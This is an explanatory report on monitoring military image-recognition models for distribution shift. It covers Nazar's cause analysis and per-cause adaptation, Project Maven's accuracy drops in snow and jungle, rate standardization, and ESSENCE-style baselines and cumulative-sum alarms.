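In its "counterfactual" step, Nazar edits the log and checks whether enough flags remain to support another explanation. The term is too strong, because Nazar does not work out what the model would have done with the same scene on a clear day.

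Clearing flags can also make Nazar misdescribe a real second cause. Suppose half of a fleet's flights are in snow, a tenth of its drones have faulty cameras, and the detector flags every snowy image and every image from a faulty camera. Once Nazar has cleared the flags on the snowy entries, the faulty cameras have a flag rate of only 50%, just under the minimum. Nazar then tries the narrower combinations that it had merged earlier, and would report a problem with those cameras in clear weather, which might lead an engineer to look for glare. Analysts can avoid this by excluding the snowy entries and comparing the faulty cameras' 100% flag rate with the ordinary rate of the other cameras.

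### How well Nazar recovered the causes

The researchers tested the method on photographs of 201 classes of animal. They emulated 16 devices in each location and sent each device an average of two images a day. They took historical weather records for each location and added artificial rain, snow or fog to the photographs from days with that weather.

The detector itself was poor. On a set of images of which half had been altered in one of 16 ways, its best F1 score was about 0.73. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct:

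F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of altered images the detector flags, FP is the number of unaltered images it flags, and FN is the number of altered images it misses. A detector that flagged every image in such a set would score 0.67. A detector that caught 80% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 39% of the unaltered ones would score 0.73.

The analysis of causes worked much better. Hao and colleagues applied different combinations of rain, snow and fog over 14 days and checked whether Nazar sorted the images into the right groups. They used the Fowlkes–Mallows score, which is based on pairs of images in the same group. It is the geometric mean of the share of Nazar's pairs that are correct and the share of the true pairs that Nazar found, so a perfect score is 1.

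| Weather effects applied | Ranking alone | With set reduction | With both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 0.919 | 0.919 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Fog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fog and snow | 0.891 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Fog and rain | 0.921 | 0.921 | 1 |
| Snow and rain | 0.926 | 0.934 | 1 |
| All three | 0.917 | 0.919 | 1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from editing the flags. Set reduction alone changed the score in only two of the eight cases, and by less than 0.01. The table is also good evidence for pooling flags in general. A detector hardly better than one that flags everything still led to the right cause in seven of the eight cases, because its errors were spread across all kinds of weather while the real effect was limited to some.

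The test was also easy because the log had a weather field that was always correct, and by default every photograph from a rainy day got the rain effect. In a real theater, rain may fall for twenty minutes on one side of a valley. A log that records "rain" for the whole day would mix images taken in the rain with dry ones, which would pull the risk ratio toward 1.

### A lens fault that looks like a place

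Nazar looks for logged attributes that often occur together with flags, so a cause that nobody logged cannot appear in its ranking. Hao and colleagues give the example of a lens manufacturer whose product corrupts images. If the log has no field for the lens, Nazar may attribute the flags to a device model, a location or individual devices, and a person has to find the real cause.

A small calculation shows how convincing the wrong answer can be. Suppose 60 drones fly in three sectors, 20 in each. Twenty of them have lenses from a bad batch, and 16 of those 20 happen to fly in the northern sector, with two in each of the others. The detector flags 25% of images taken through a bad lens and 5% of the rest, wherever the drone is. If all drones take the same number of images, then:

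- the northern flag rate is (16 × 25% + 4 × 5%) / 20, or 21%
- the flag rate in each of the other sectors is (2 × 25% + 18 × 5%) / 20, or 7%

The risk ratio for the northern sector is 3, although the sector itself has no effect on the flag rate. If the log had a field for the lens batch, that field would have a risk ratio of 5 and rank first. Flag rates among drones with the same kind of lens would then be identical in all three sectors.

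Even without that field, the log can help analysts find the cause if it identifies each drone. A change in the northern terrain should raise the rate for all 20 drones there. In this example, 16 of them have a rate of 25% and four have a rate of 5%, while a few drones far to the south also have a rate of 25%. Analysts should therefore compare flag rates across drones before concluding that a location is the cause.

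This check is impossible in the five-row log because android_21 appears only in New York and android_42 only in Helsinki. Each device's numbers are therefore the same as its location's, and more entries of the same kind would not separate the effect of the device from that of the place. A fleet commander can separate them by swapping a few drones between sectors. If the high flag rate moves with the drones, the fault is in the machines, and if it stays in the sector, something there has changed.

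A military log would need fields for each of the likely causes:

| Field | What analysts can check with it |
|---|---|
| Time of the image and time the entry arrived | When the rise began, and whether entries are late or missing |
| Unit, aircraft and sortie | Whether a few machines or flights account for the flags |
| Position, altitude and camera angle | Whether the terrain or the viewpoint has changed |
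| Mission type | Whether the mix of missions has changed |
| Weather and light, measured on board | Whether conditions explain the flags |
| Camera type, lens batch and last service | Whether a part is faulty or worn |
| Versions of the model, the detector and the image-processing software | Whether an update changed the flag rate |
| Confidence score and threshold | Whether the old threshold would have given the same flags |

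Nazar derives the weather from the location, which is risky in a war. If an adversary jams or falsifies satellite navigation, the logged position will be wrong, and so will the weather looked up for it. Hao and colleagues recommend an exhaustive list of attributes, but each additional attribute multiplies the number of combinations in which a high ratio can appear by chance.

### Repairing the model for one cause at a time

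Once Nazar finds a cause, it makes a version of the model for that cause and sends it to the devices. This helps because models small enough for mobile devices can learn only a limited range of scenes and do poorly outside it (*Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift*, 2025).

Nazar repairs the model without labels, using a method called TENT, which adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its answers to a batch of new images. Nazar changes only the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. In ResNet50, one of the networks tested, these layers take up 0.4 megabytes, compared with 92 for the whole model, so even a drone with a slow link could receive a new version. The process took 49.5 minutes on average from the start of the analysis to the finished versions, including 46 seconds to find the causes.

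To measure the benefit of adapting to each cause separately, Hao and colleagues divided the animal photographs into 17 parts and altered 16 of them in different ways. The original model named 38.7% of the animals correctly. One model adapted to all of the images together reached 42.4%, and separate models for each part reached 61.5%. The 61.5% result assumes that the cause of every alteration is known exactly, so it is an upper limit on what Nazar's own analysis could achieve with this method. The gain also depends on the adaptation method. With an alternative called MEMO, adapting by cause reached only 42.3%.

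If the cause is misidentified, devices can receive a version that performs much worse on their pictures. The version adapted to fog correctly identified 66.7% of the animals in foggy pictures, but only 16.4% in pictures with other alterations and 26.8% in unaltered ones, compared with 74.6% for the version meant for unaltered pictures. In the lens example, if the northern sector were mistaken for the cause, four northern drones with good lenses would receive a version meant for damaged ones, and four drones elsewhere with damaged lenses would go unrepaired.

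The researchers also tested the full Nazar system on street scenes photographed from cars in European cities, again with artificial weather. Average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than with one model adapted to everything, depending on the network. This result is more relevant to a fleet than the 61.5% figure because Nazar had to find the causes itself.

In one test on the animal photographs, where each location had a few very common species and the weather effects were moderate, Nazar did no better than adapting to everything, because each version learned from too narrow a range of animals. Collecting images for twice as long before each repair gave Nazar a lead of 0.9%. A sector where most of the traffic is one type of truck could cause the same problem. The flag rate also rose when a few species dominated, because some animals are harder for the model to classify. So a sector may produce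 more flags simply because it has more of the vehicles that are hard to classify, even if all of them are familiar.

### Why flags fall after a repair

After the repair, altered images produced no more flags than unaltered ones, as long as each image went to the matching version. Hao and colleagues count this as a success because Nazar should not keep reporting snow it has already dealt with.

However, a drop in flags is poor evidence that the repair worked. TENT concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, which raises the top confidence the detector checks. Flags would therefore tend to fall even if the model had become more confident in wrong answers. MEMO also rewards confident answers, and when the researchers used it to adapt one model to all the data, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 30.3%. A commander watching only the flag rate could mistake such a repair for an improvement.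 Checking accuracy requires labeled images from the field, and getting them is the harder part of military retraining.

The baseline has to change along with the model. If a fleet's flag rate in snow was 15% before the repair and is 6% afterward, a rise to 10% the following week is a warning, even though it would look like an improvement against the old baseline. Nazar makes this more complicated because a device stores several versions of the model and picks one for each image, preferring the version that matches the most attributes. A single flight that starts in clear air and ends in snow may use two versions, and each version needs its own baseline. Hao (2026), in *Proactive Tracking and Adaptation of Model Derivatives for Reliable Machine Learning Systems*, a dissertation that includes Nazar, notes that such variants complicate debugging and coordinated updates even when they differ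 only slightly.

### A software update that set off the alarm

Ordinary updates have the same effect as repairs. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update at the University of Stuttgart, where four unmanned ground vehicles park themselves with the help of seven programs on central servers. The researchers measured the programs' processor and memory use every second. Three statistical tests compared new measurements with older ones, and the system raised an alarm only if all three found a difference.

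The researchers then installed an update that included changes to scheduling. Before the update, processor use by the program that manages parking spaces had stayed between 22% and 52% of its scale. Afterward, it swung between zero and nearly 100%. The alarm came 10 minutes after the update. Requiring the tests to agree caused part of the delay, but it was a sensible precaution. Before the update, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had measured a distance of 0.1475, just under its limit of 0.15, so on its own it could easily have raised a false alarm.

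The update also made the system worse at finding faults. Its F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52, and retraining with simulated expert corrections raised it to 0.65. The alarm was therefore useful, but the software update had caused it, and an analyst who attributed it to a change in the streets or the vehicles would have been wrong. Weiß and colleagues studied server loads rather than image flags, and only one update on one test system. Their case shows that an update can set off a drift alarm, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in a fleet of drones.

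Operators can measure the effect of an update by installing it in stages. Suppose half of the drones in every sector get the new software, and in the following week the old version flags 6% of images and the new one flags 12%. The two groups flew in the same places at the same time, so the update is the likely reason for the difference, and the new version needs a baseline about twice as high. If the rates later rise to 9% and 18%, both have gone up by half, so the cause must be something the two groups share.

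When only the threshold has changed, analysts do not need a staged installation. They can apply the old threshold to the logged confidence scores and count the flags it would have produced. A new model changes the scores, so analysts have to run both models on the same stored images. Nazar's 1% upload would provide 100 such images from a week of 10,000. At a flag rate of 6%, the standard error for 100 images is 2.4 percentage points, so a usable baseline would require several weeks of uploads.

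These comparisons depend on many drones running the same version for at least some weeks, and some engineers are moving away from this. *Remembrall* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each drone or dashboard camera retrains its own model every 30 seconds by default, without waiting for a sign of shift. A larger model on the device supplies the labels. The work is done on the device because sending video continuously to a server is often impractical over weak links. On 50 hours of real footage, the system's median accuracy was 18% to 45% higher than that of two earlier systems.

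The design may appeal to armed forces for the same reason. But within minutes of takeoff, each drone in such a fleet would be running a different model, so their flag rates would have no common baseline. The fleet could keep one by also installing the same fixed model on every drone. Each drone would run it on one image in a hundred and log only the score. Because this model never changes, retraining could not cause a rise in its flag rate.

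## Geography, season and mission mix: image recognition in Project Maven

Moving a fleet of drones to different terrain can double its flag rate, even if every drone runs the same unchanging model. The best public evidence of how such a move affects military image recognition comes from Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because US drones were filming more than analysts could watch.

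### From desert to jungle and snow

Maven's early training footage came mostly from the Middle East, where US drones were flying. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, the models eventually became good enough in desert conditions but did worse elsewhere. In the Philippines, she told The Wire China, the objects were different and the background was mostly green, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, she said, the models could not recognize tanks, distinguish intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, or find objects in snow. The Maven team collected satellite images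 of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the models. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, but that took time.

The most widely repeated figures date from 2024. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites Bloomberg as reporting that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% but for objects in general, not just tanks. It adds that the training data emphasized deserts and that success rates dropped in other environments.

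These second-hand figures are only a rough guide. Neither account gives the number of images or how often Maven marked a target that was not there. The comparison with soldiers is also uncertain, because Manson says the Maven team lacked a human baseline and struggled to tell whether the models were better or worse than people.

These figures all measure accuracy, not flag rates. A model that correctly identifies 30% of tanks in snow could flag most of its snowy images or hardly any. If it misses a snow-covered tank completely, it produces no answer or confidence score for that tank, so a detector that checks the confidence of each answer has nothing to flag. The figures do show that terrain and weather can halve a military model's accuracy, so flag rates probably differ between conditions too.

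People noticed at least one of these declines without relying on flag counts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Soldiers saw a model's performance degrade as the weather changed. The model still worked, but they consulted the developers, who improved it across different kinds of weather. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day development and testing cycles, timed to the exercises. A unit without developers nearby would have to notice the decline in some other way.

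### Maven in 2026

The 2024 figures are more than two years old. The military was already using the Maven Smart System in 2024. This platform, from the software company Palantir, combines detections from drone video and satellite images with many other kinds of data. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps widened access again on October 1.

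*DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a March memo gave officials until the end of September to make Maven a permanent program with its own funding. The memo also moved oversight of the program from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon has since rebranded that office as the Super Intelligence Office. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) want the office to share more information with the public.

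No current accuracy figures by terrain or season appear to be public. The Department of War's inspector general has examined part of the program, but the final report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified. Manson told The Wire China that recognition of Chinese ships was still less accurate than anyone would want, despite a large effort since 2023 to collect images. On boats with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking.

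### How a change of mix moves the pooled rate

Every US combatant command now uses Maven, so the mix of terrain in its images changes whenever the military shifts its effort from one region to another. A change in terrain can change the flag rate. In a hypothetical fleet, for example, the detector flags 4% of images taken over desert and 20% of those taken over snow. Desert and snow are two strata, or groups of inputs that the fleet gathers under similar conditions.

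In January, 90% of the images come from desert and 10% from snow, so the pooled flag rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 5.6%. In February, the commander sends more drones north, and the images are half desert and half snow. The pooled rate more than doubles to 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12%, although the flag rate within each stratum has not changed. This is a composition effect, a change in the pooled rate that comes only from a change in each stratum's share of the images.

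In March, the drones return south and the mix is 90/10 again, but the flag rates have risen to 6% in desert and 25% in snow. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7.9%, which is a third lower than in February even though both of the rates it combines have risen. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A commander watching only the pooled rate would have wrongly raised the alarm in February and wrongly called it off in March.

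Missions can have the same effect as terrain. Drones that escort convoys film vehicles up close, while drones that watch a border film them from far away and at a low angle. If the distant pictures produce more flags, a month of border patrols will raise the pooled flag rate even when nothing at the border is new.

### Standardizing to a fixed mix

The remedy is to calculate what the flag rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same. The pooled rate is

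r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the flag rate in stratum i and wᵢ is that stratum's share of the month's images. Direct standardization replaces the changing shares wᵢ with fixed weights Wᵢ:

r* = Σ Wᵢrᵢ

Epidemiologists use this method to compare death rates between a young population and an old one. With February's 50/50 mix as the fixed weights, March's standardized rate is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 25%, or 15.5%:

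| | Desert / snow mix | Flag rate in desert | Flag rate in snow | Pooled rate | Standardized to 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90/10 | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 12% |
| February | 50/50 | 4% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| March | 90/10 | 6% | 25% | 7.9% | 15.5% |

The standardized rate is flat from January to February and rises in March, as it should.

Analysts can also divide a change in the pooled rate into two parts, using a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. The first part is the effect of changes in the strata's flag rates. Analysts multiply each stratum's rise from February to March by its average share over the two months and add the results, which gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 points. The second part is the effect of the changing mix. They multiply each stratum's change in share by its average flag rate and add the results, which gives 0.4 × 5 − 0.4 × 22.5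 = −7 points. Together, the two parts account for the 4.1-point fall in the pooled rate. A commander who receives both numbers can see that flag rates rose within the strata even though the move south lowered the pooled rate.

The choice of weights affects the measured change. With the 90/10 mix as the standard, the rate rises from 5.6% to 7.9% in March, an increase of 41%. With the 50/50 mix, it rises by 29%. If flag rates rise in one stratum and fall in another, the weights can even determine whether the standardized rate rises or falls. For example, if the flag rate rose from 4% to 7% in desert and fell from 20% to 15% in snow, the standardized rate would rise from 5.6% to 7.8% with 90/10 weights but fall from 12% to 11% with 50/50 weights. A fleet should therefore fix its weights in advance and always report the separate rates beside the combined one.

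### Strata with few flights or none

Standardization can give a lot of weight to very little data. Suppose the fleet flew 100 sorties in March, 90 over desert and 10 over snow, with 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.2 between flags on the same sortie. The ten snowy sorties then carry as much information as about 49 independent frames, and their 25% flag rate has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. If desert and snow get equal weight, those ten sorties count for half of the result, so the standardized rate of 15.5% has a standard error of 3.1 points. The rise since February is 3.5 points, barely larger than that error. With 90/10 weights the rise is only 2.3 points, but its standard error is 1.2, so the evidence for a change is stronger. Both comparisons treat the earlier rates as exact and therefore overstate the evidence.

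Finer strata make the problem worse. Three regions, four seasons and five mission types give 60 strata, so 100 sorties would average fewer than two per stratum.

Some conditions have no baseline flag rate. If the fleet moves to a jungle where it has never flown and the detector flags 30% of the images, analysts cannot tell whether 30% is normal for jungle or unusual. Maven was in this position in the Philippines. Changing the weights cannot supply the missing rate. Analysts should leave jungle out of the standardized figure, report it separately, and label a sample of its images to find out how well the model works there.

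The effects of region and season can also be impossible to separate. Suppose the fleet has flown in the southern desert only in summer, with a flag rate of 4%, and in the north only in winter, with a rate of 20%. The 16-point difference might be due to the northern landscape, the winter or both. A few weeks of northern flights in summer would help separate the two effects. If those flights had a flag rate of 6%, season would account for about 14 of the 16 points and region for 2, provided that winter has a similar effect in both places.

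In early 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The place, weather and targets all changed at once, so analysts could not have used a log of novelty flags from those weeks to work out how much each change mattered.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a remedy for strata that have some flights but not enough. It moves each stratum's flag rate toward the average of similar strata, and moves it further when there is less evidence:

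estimate = B × (stratum's own rate) + (1 − B) × (group average)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of sorties in the stratum, σ is the standard deviation of flag rates between sorties, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between similar strata. Suppose snowy sectors have an average flag rate of 20%, τ is 5 points, and σ is 18 points, as a correlation of 0.2 implies. If one sector's observed rate of 40% comes from three sorties, B is 0.19 and the sector's estimated true rate is 24%. With 30 sorties, B is 0.70 and the estimate is 34%.

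The method also gives a provisional baseline of 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, for a snowy sector where the fleet has not yet flown. It cannot do this for jungle, because there are no similar strata to borrow from. An average of the desert and snow baselines would be unreliable, since there is no reason to expect the jungle baseline to lie between them.

Partial pooling can hide the change a commander wants to find. If new enemy equipment caused the 40% rate, an estimate of 24% leaves out most of its effect. Analysts should use partial pooling to set the baseline from earlier, quiet months, then compare the sector's new, unadjusted rate with it. In a new sector with the provisional baseline, a rate of 40% over three sorties is 1.7 standard deviations above the baseline, which could easily be chance. The same rate over 30 sorties is 3.3 standard deviations above it and is worth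 investigating.

### Known hard conditions and new ones

The rises in February and March call for different responses. The February rise occurred because the fleet spent more time in a condition already known to be hard. In March something changed within the conditions, so analysts have to look for a cause, for example by ranking the attributes in the log as Nazar does.

But a rise in the flag rate that disappears after standardization may still matter a great deal. Suppose the model identifies 60% of targets correctly in desert and 30% in snow, roughly Maven's reported figures. Its overall accuracy then falls from 57% in January, with the 90/10 mix, to 45% in February, with the 50/50 mix. The standardized flag rate stays at 12%, and standardized accuracy would stay at 45%, even though the units in the north are relying on a model that gets most of its targets wrong.

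A commander therefore also needs the unadjusted accuracy, both for each stratum and for the current mix. If it falls below a set minimum, units must stop relying on the model or have people check every answer. The minimum should be the same in winter and summer. Otherwise, a model's failure last winter becomes the baseline for this winter, and the failure looks normal. When scores were poor in snow, the Maven team collected new images and retrained the models instead of accepting the scores as a seasonal pattern.

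Adjustment can also hide real changes in the theater. If the commander sent drones north in February because enemy forces had moved there, the change in the mix of flights resulted from a change in conditions. Analysts should therefore report the shift in flights along with the standardized rate. They should also define strata by facts they know before takeoff, such as terrain, season and mission. If they created a stratum for "sectors with unfamiliar vehicles", the adjustment would hide the arrival of those vehicles.

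### Monitoring each site or the whole fleet

A fleet can test each place against its own baseline instead of combining strata into one number. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues compared the two approaches in a medical simulation, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025). Their model used scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate a patient's breast cancer. They treated four data sources as separate hospitals, added artificial shifts to the model's output probabilities, and looked for the shifts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They ran each of 27 combinations of shift strength, shift length and window size 500 times.

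The monitoring schemes differed in what they compared with what:

| Data tested | Reference data | Shifted batches detected | False alarms on unshifted batches | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites together | All sites | 55% | 7% | 0.671 |
| Each site | The same site | 86% | 14% | 0.774 |
| Each site | All sites | 90% | 35% | 0.723 |
| Each site | The site's first batch in use | 66% | 20% | 0.685 |
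| Each site | A blend of all sites and the site itself | 82% | 21% | 0.743 |

Central monitoring missed almost half of the shifted batches, probably because data from unaffected hospitals diluted the shift. Testing each site against its own past found far more of them but also raised twice as many false alarms. The 35% false-alarm rate in the third row shows the risk of giving all units in a fleet one common baseline. A hospital whose patients or scanners differ from the average can look abnormal every month, just as a unit stationed in snow would.

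The blended reference resembles partial pooling in that it begins with data from all sites and gradually gives more weight to the site's own data. But Rafael-Palou and colleagues reduced the weight of the common data on a schedule, while partial pooling sets the weight according to how much evidence the site has. The blend did better than relying on a site's first batch, as a fleet would if it used its first week in a new sector as the baseline.

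The simulation is modest evidence because two of the four sites had only 11 and 14 reference cases, the scores varied widely between runs, and the shifts were artificial and abrupt. The researchers measured whether the tests found a shift, but not whether the model had become less accurate.

A shift that affects every site slightly is a different problem, and there pooling has the advantage. Suppose a fleet flies 460 sorties, 23 in each of 20 sectors, with the same correlation of 0.2 and an ordinary flag rate of 6%:

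| What happens | Rise in the affected sector's own rate | Rise in the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sector rises from 6% to 16% | 4.5 standard errors | 1.0 standard error |
| All 20 sectors rise from 6% to 7.5% | 0.7 standard errors in each | 3.0 standard errors |

A fleet can use local monitoring to catch a sudden change in one sector and pooled monitoring to catch a slight change across the theater. Both can run on the same log, with the pooled rate standardized to a fixed mix.

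It can also count how many sectors raise an alarm at once. Rafael-Palou and colleagues use the share of sites in alarm to measure how widespread a shift is. At the simulation's false-alarm rate of 14%, a fleet with 20 sectors would produce about three false alarms per round of tests, so three alarms would be weak evidence of a shift. Eight at once would be very unlikely if the false alarms were independent, and would point to a shared cause, such as the weather, the enemy or a software update.

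## Detecting a rise against a seasonal baseline: the ESSENCE surveillance system

To test every sector of a theater every day, analysts need to predict how many flags each sector should produce and to limit false alarms. US military epidemiologists have worked on the same two problems since 1999. They use ESSENCE, the Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-based Epidemics, to look for disease outbreaks in military clinic records.

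### From clinic visits to alerts

The 1999 pilot of ESSENCE collected diagnoses from military outpatient visits in and around Washington (Pavlin and Cox, *ESSENCE*). The early work grew out of fears of a bioterrorist attack around January 1, 2000, according to Burkom, Loschen and colleagues in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* (2021). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the military extended the system to all its treatment facilities worldwide. According to the Military Health System's *ESSENCE Fact Sheet* (2025), it now covers over 9.5 million people and holds five years of records, including prescriptions and laboratory results. The Military Health System dates the official launch to 2003 and, in December 2025, described the system as in use at medical facilities around the world. The US Centers for Disease Control and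 Prevention (CDC) adopted a civilian version in 2014.

ESSENCE sorts each visit into a syndrome, a group of related complaints. A record that mentions nausea or vomiting, for example, goes into the gastrointestinal group. The system then compares the day's count for each syndrome with the count expected for that day. If the count is unusually high, an epidemiologist receives an alert and can look at the records behind it. Burkom and colleagues stress that an alert does not establish an outbreak, and that successful users never base a response on alerts alone.

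A fleet could count flagged images in each sector as ESSENCE counts visits for a syndrome at each clinic. The fleet would have an advantage because its log records exactly how many images the model processed, while clinics rarely know how many people they serve. Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2008) note in *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms* that the number of people served is particularly hard to estimate for military hospitals because military families move so often.

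Monitoring a fleet differs from monitoring disease in other ways. An adversary who learns about an alarm can try to avoid it, as germs cannot, by bringing in new equipment a few vehicles at a time, or can put out strange-looking decoys until analysts stop taking alarms seriously. Drones, unlike clinics, move around, so a sector's flags may come from different aircraft and missions each week. New vehicles may also stay for the rest of the war, whereas most outbreaks end within weeks.

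### How ESSENCE predicts a normal day

In the 2008 account, ESSENCE first fits a regression to a baseline of recent days, with terms for the day of the week, holidays, the day after a holiday and a straight-line trend. If the regression explains more than 60% of the variation in the baseline, measured by adjusted R², ESSENCE uses it to predict the current day's count. Otherwise it uses a weighted average of recent counts, which suits small or irregular numbers better. The CDC's published code for the civilian version uses the same 60% rule and a 28-day baseline. It leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day so that the first cases of an outbreak do not raise the prediction.

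Neither method has a seasonal term. The developers left it out because many data sources have too little history, and because changes in record-keeping, behavior and weather make last year's data a poor guide to this year's. ESSENCE follows the seasons only by moving its baseline forward each day. This usually works because seasonal conditions change little over the four weeks of the baseline, but the baseline lags when they change quickly.

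The details of the baseline matter a great deal. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested them on diagnoses from 308 Defense Department facilities. They added artificial cases to real daily counts and measured how often an algorithm noticed. Each version of the algorithm raised an alert on 1% of ordinary facility-days, so the improvements did not come from extra alerts:

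| Version of the algorithm | Added cases detected |
|---|---|
| Raw counts, seven-day baseline | 40.6% |
| Also adjusts for total visits | 43.9% |
| Also sets a minimum standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.2 | 70.8% |
| Also lengthens the baseline to 28 days | 79.4% |
| Also separates weekdays from weekends and holidays | 82.0% |

The contribution of the adjustment for total visits is hard to see from the order of the rows. With the minimum standard deviation already set to 1, the adjustment raised detection from 52.3% to 70.8%. The minimum helps because a few quiet days can bring the measured standard deviation close to zero, making a single case look extraordinary. A sector with few flights would have the same problem.

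Separating weekdays from weekends helped the military clinics, many of which close on weekends, but lowered detection in civilian emergency departments from 64.8% to 62.1%. Emergency departments are about equally busy every day, so separating the days only made the algorithm use older data. A fleet's baseline should include a weekday term only if its log has a weekly pattern. Time of day probably affects what a camera records more than the day of the week does.

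### Predicting the number of flags

For a fleet, the prediction can take the form of a regression on the logarithm of the expected number of flags, μ:

ln μ = ln n + a + region + mission + b sin(2πt/365) + c cos(2πt/365)

In this formula, n is the number of images processed (the exposure), and a sets the ordinary flag rate. The region and mission terms adjust for where and why the drones flew, so the prediction, like standardization, allows for changes in the mix of regions and missions. The sine and cosine terms together describe a yearly cycle, where t is the day of the year. Analysts estimate a, b, c and the adjustments from past flights.

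The terms add on the logarithmic scale, so their effects on the expected number of flags multiply. Suppose a sector sends 2,000 images on a midwinter day, and the average flag rate is 5%. Flags are 1.2 times as common as average in that region, 1.5 times as common in midwinter, and 0.9 times as common on that day's missions. The expected number is 2,000 × 0.05 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.9, or 162. If the detector flags 216 images, the excess is 54.

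Whether the excess is meaningful depends on how much the count varies by chance. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is then √162, or 12.7, and the excess is 4.2 standard deviations. But frames from the same flight resemble each other, so real flag counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. If the variance over past days is nine times the mean, the standard deviation is 38.2 and the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations. This extra variation is called overdispersion. Burkom and colleagues often saw it in clinic data too, where it arises because the patients do not come from one uniform population.

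*alert_nbinom*, a program for weekly disease counts, combines a yearly wave with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion. It needs a baseline of at least two years, and few fleets will have flown over the same region with the same model for that long. With only one year of data, analysts cannot tell a seasonal pattern from a one-time event, so in a new theater they may have to start with a moving baseline like the one in ESSENCE.

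### Adding up small rises

A daily excess of 1.4 standard deviations is unremarkable unless it continues for several days. Two standard methods combine the evidence from successive days. Both start from z, the number of standard deviations by which a day's count exceeds its prediction.

The exponentially weighted moving average gives the most weight to the latest day and gradually less to earlier ones:

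Eₜ = ωzₜ + (1 − ω)Eₜ₋₁

ESSENCE applies the same idea to raw counts, with two values of ω. The average with ω = 0.9 depends almost entirely on the latest day and reacts to sudden jumps, while the one with ω = 0.4 gives more weight to earlier days and picks up gradual rises.

The cumulative sum keeps a running total of the excess:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Each day, analysts add z and subtract a fixed allowance k, so ordinary variation does not build up. If the total would be negative, they set it to zero. They raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, six days of slightly high flag counts give:

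| Day | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The alarm comes on day six, although no single day was even two standard deviations above its prediction.

With these settings, and if the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the average wait for a false alarm is about 336 days. A rule applied to each day separately, with a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations, has the same false-alarm rate. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum takes about 8 days on average to raise an alarm, and the single-day rule takes about 25. After a lasting rise of three standard deviations, the single-day rule is slightly faster, at 1.7 days compared with 2.2.

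Burkom and colleagues point out that outbreaks are temporary, lasting from a few days to a month or more, whereas classical control charts look for a lasting change in the average. New enemy equipment is likely to produce a lasting change, so a cumulative sum may suit a fleet better than it suits a clinic. With any method, analysts have to include overdispersion when they compute z. In the example above, the Poisson formula gave 4.2 for a day when the correct value was 1.4, and a cumulative sum of such values would raise an alarm almost constantly.

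Only high counts trigger clinic alerts, because low counts usually mean that a clinic closed or a computer failed. Fleet operators should investigate both high and low counts of flags, because a sudden absence of flags could mean that the detector has stopped working.

### Finding clusters in space and time

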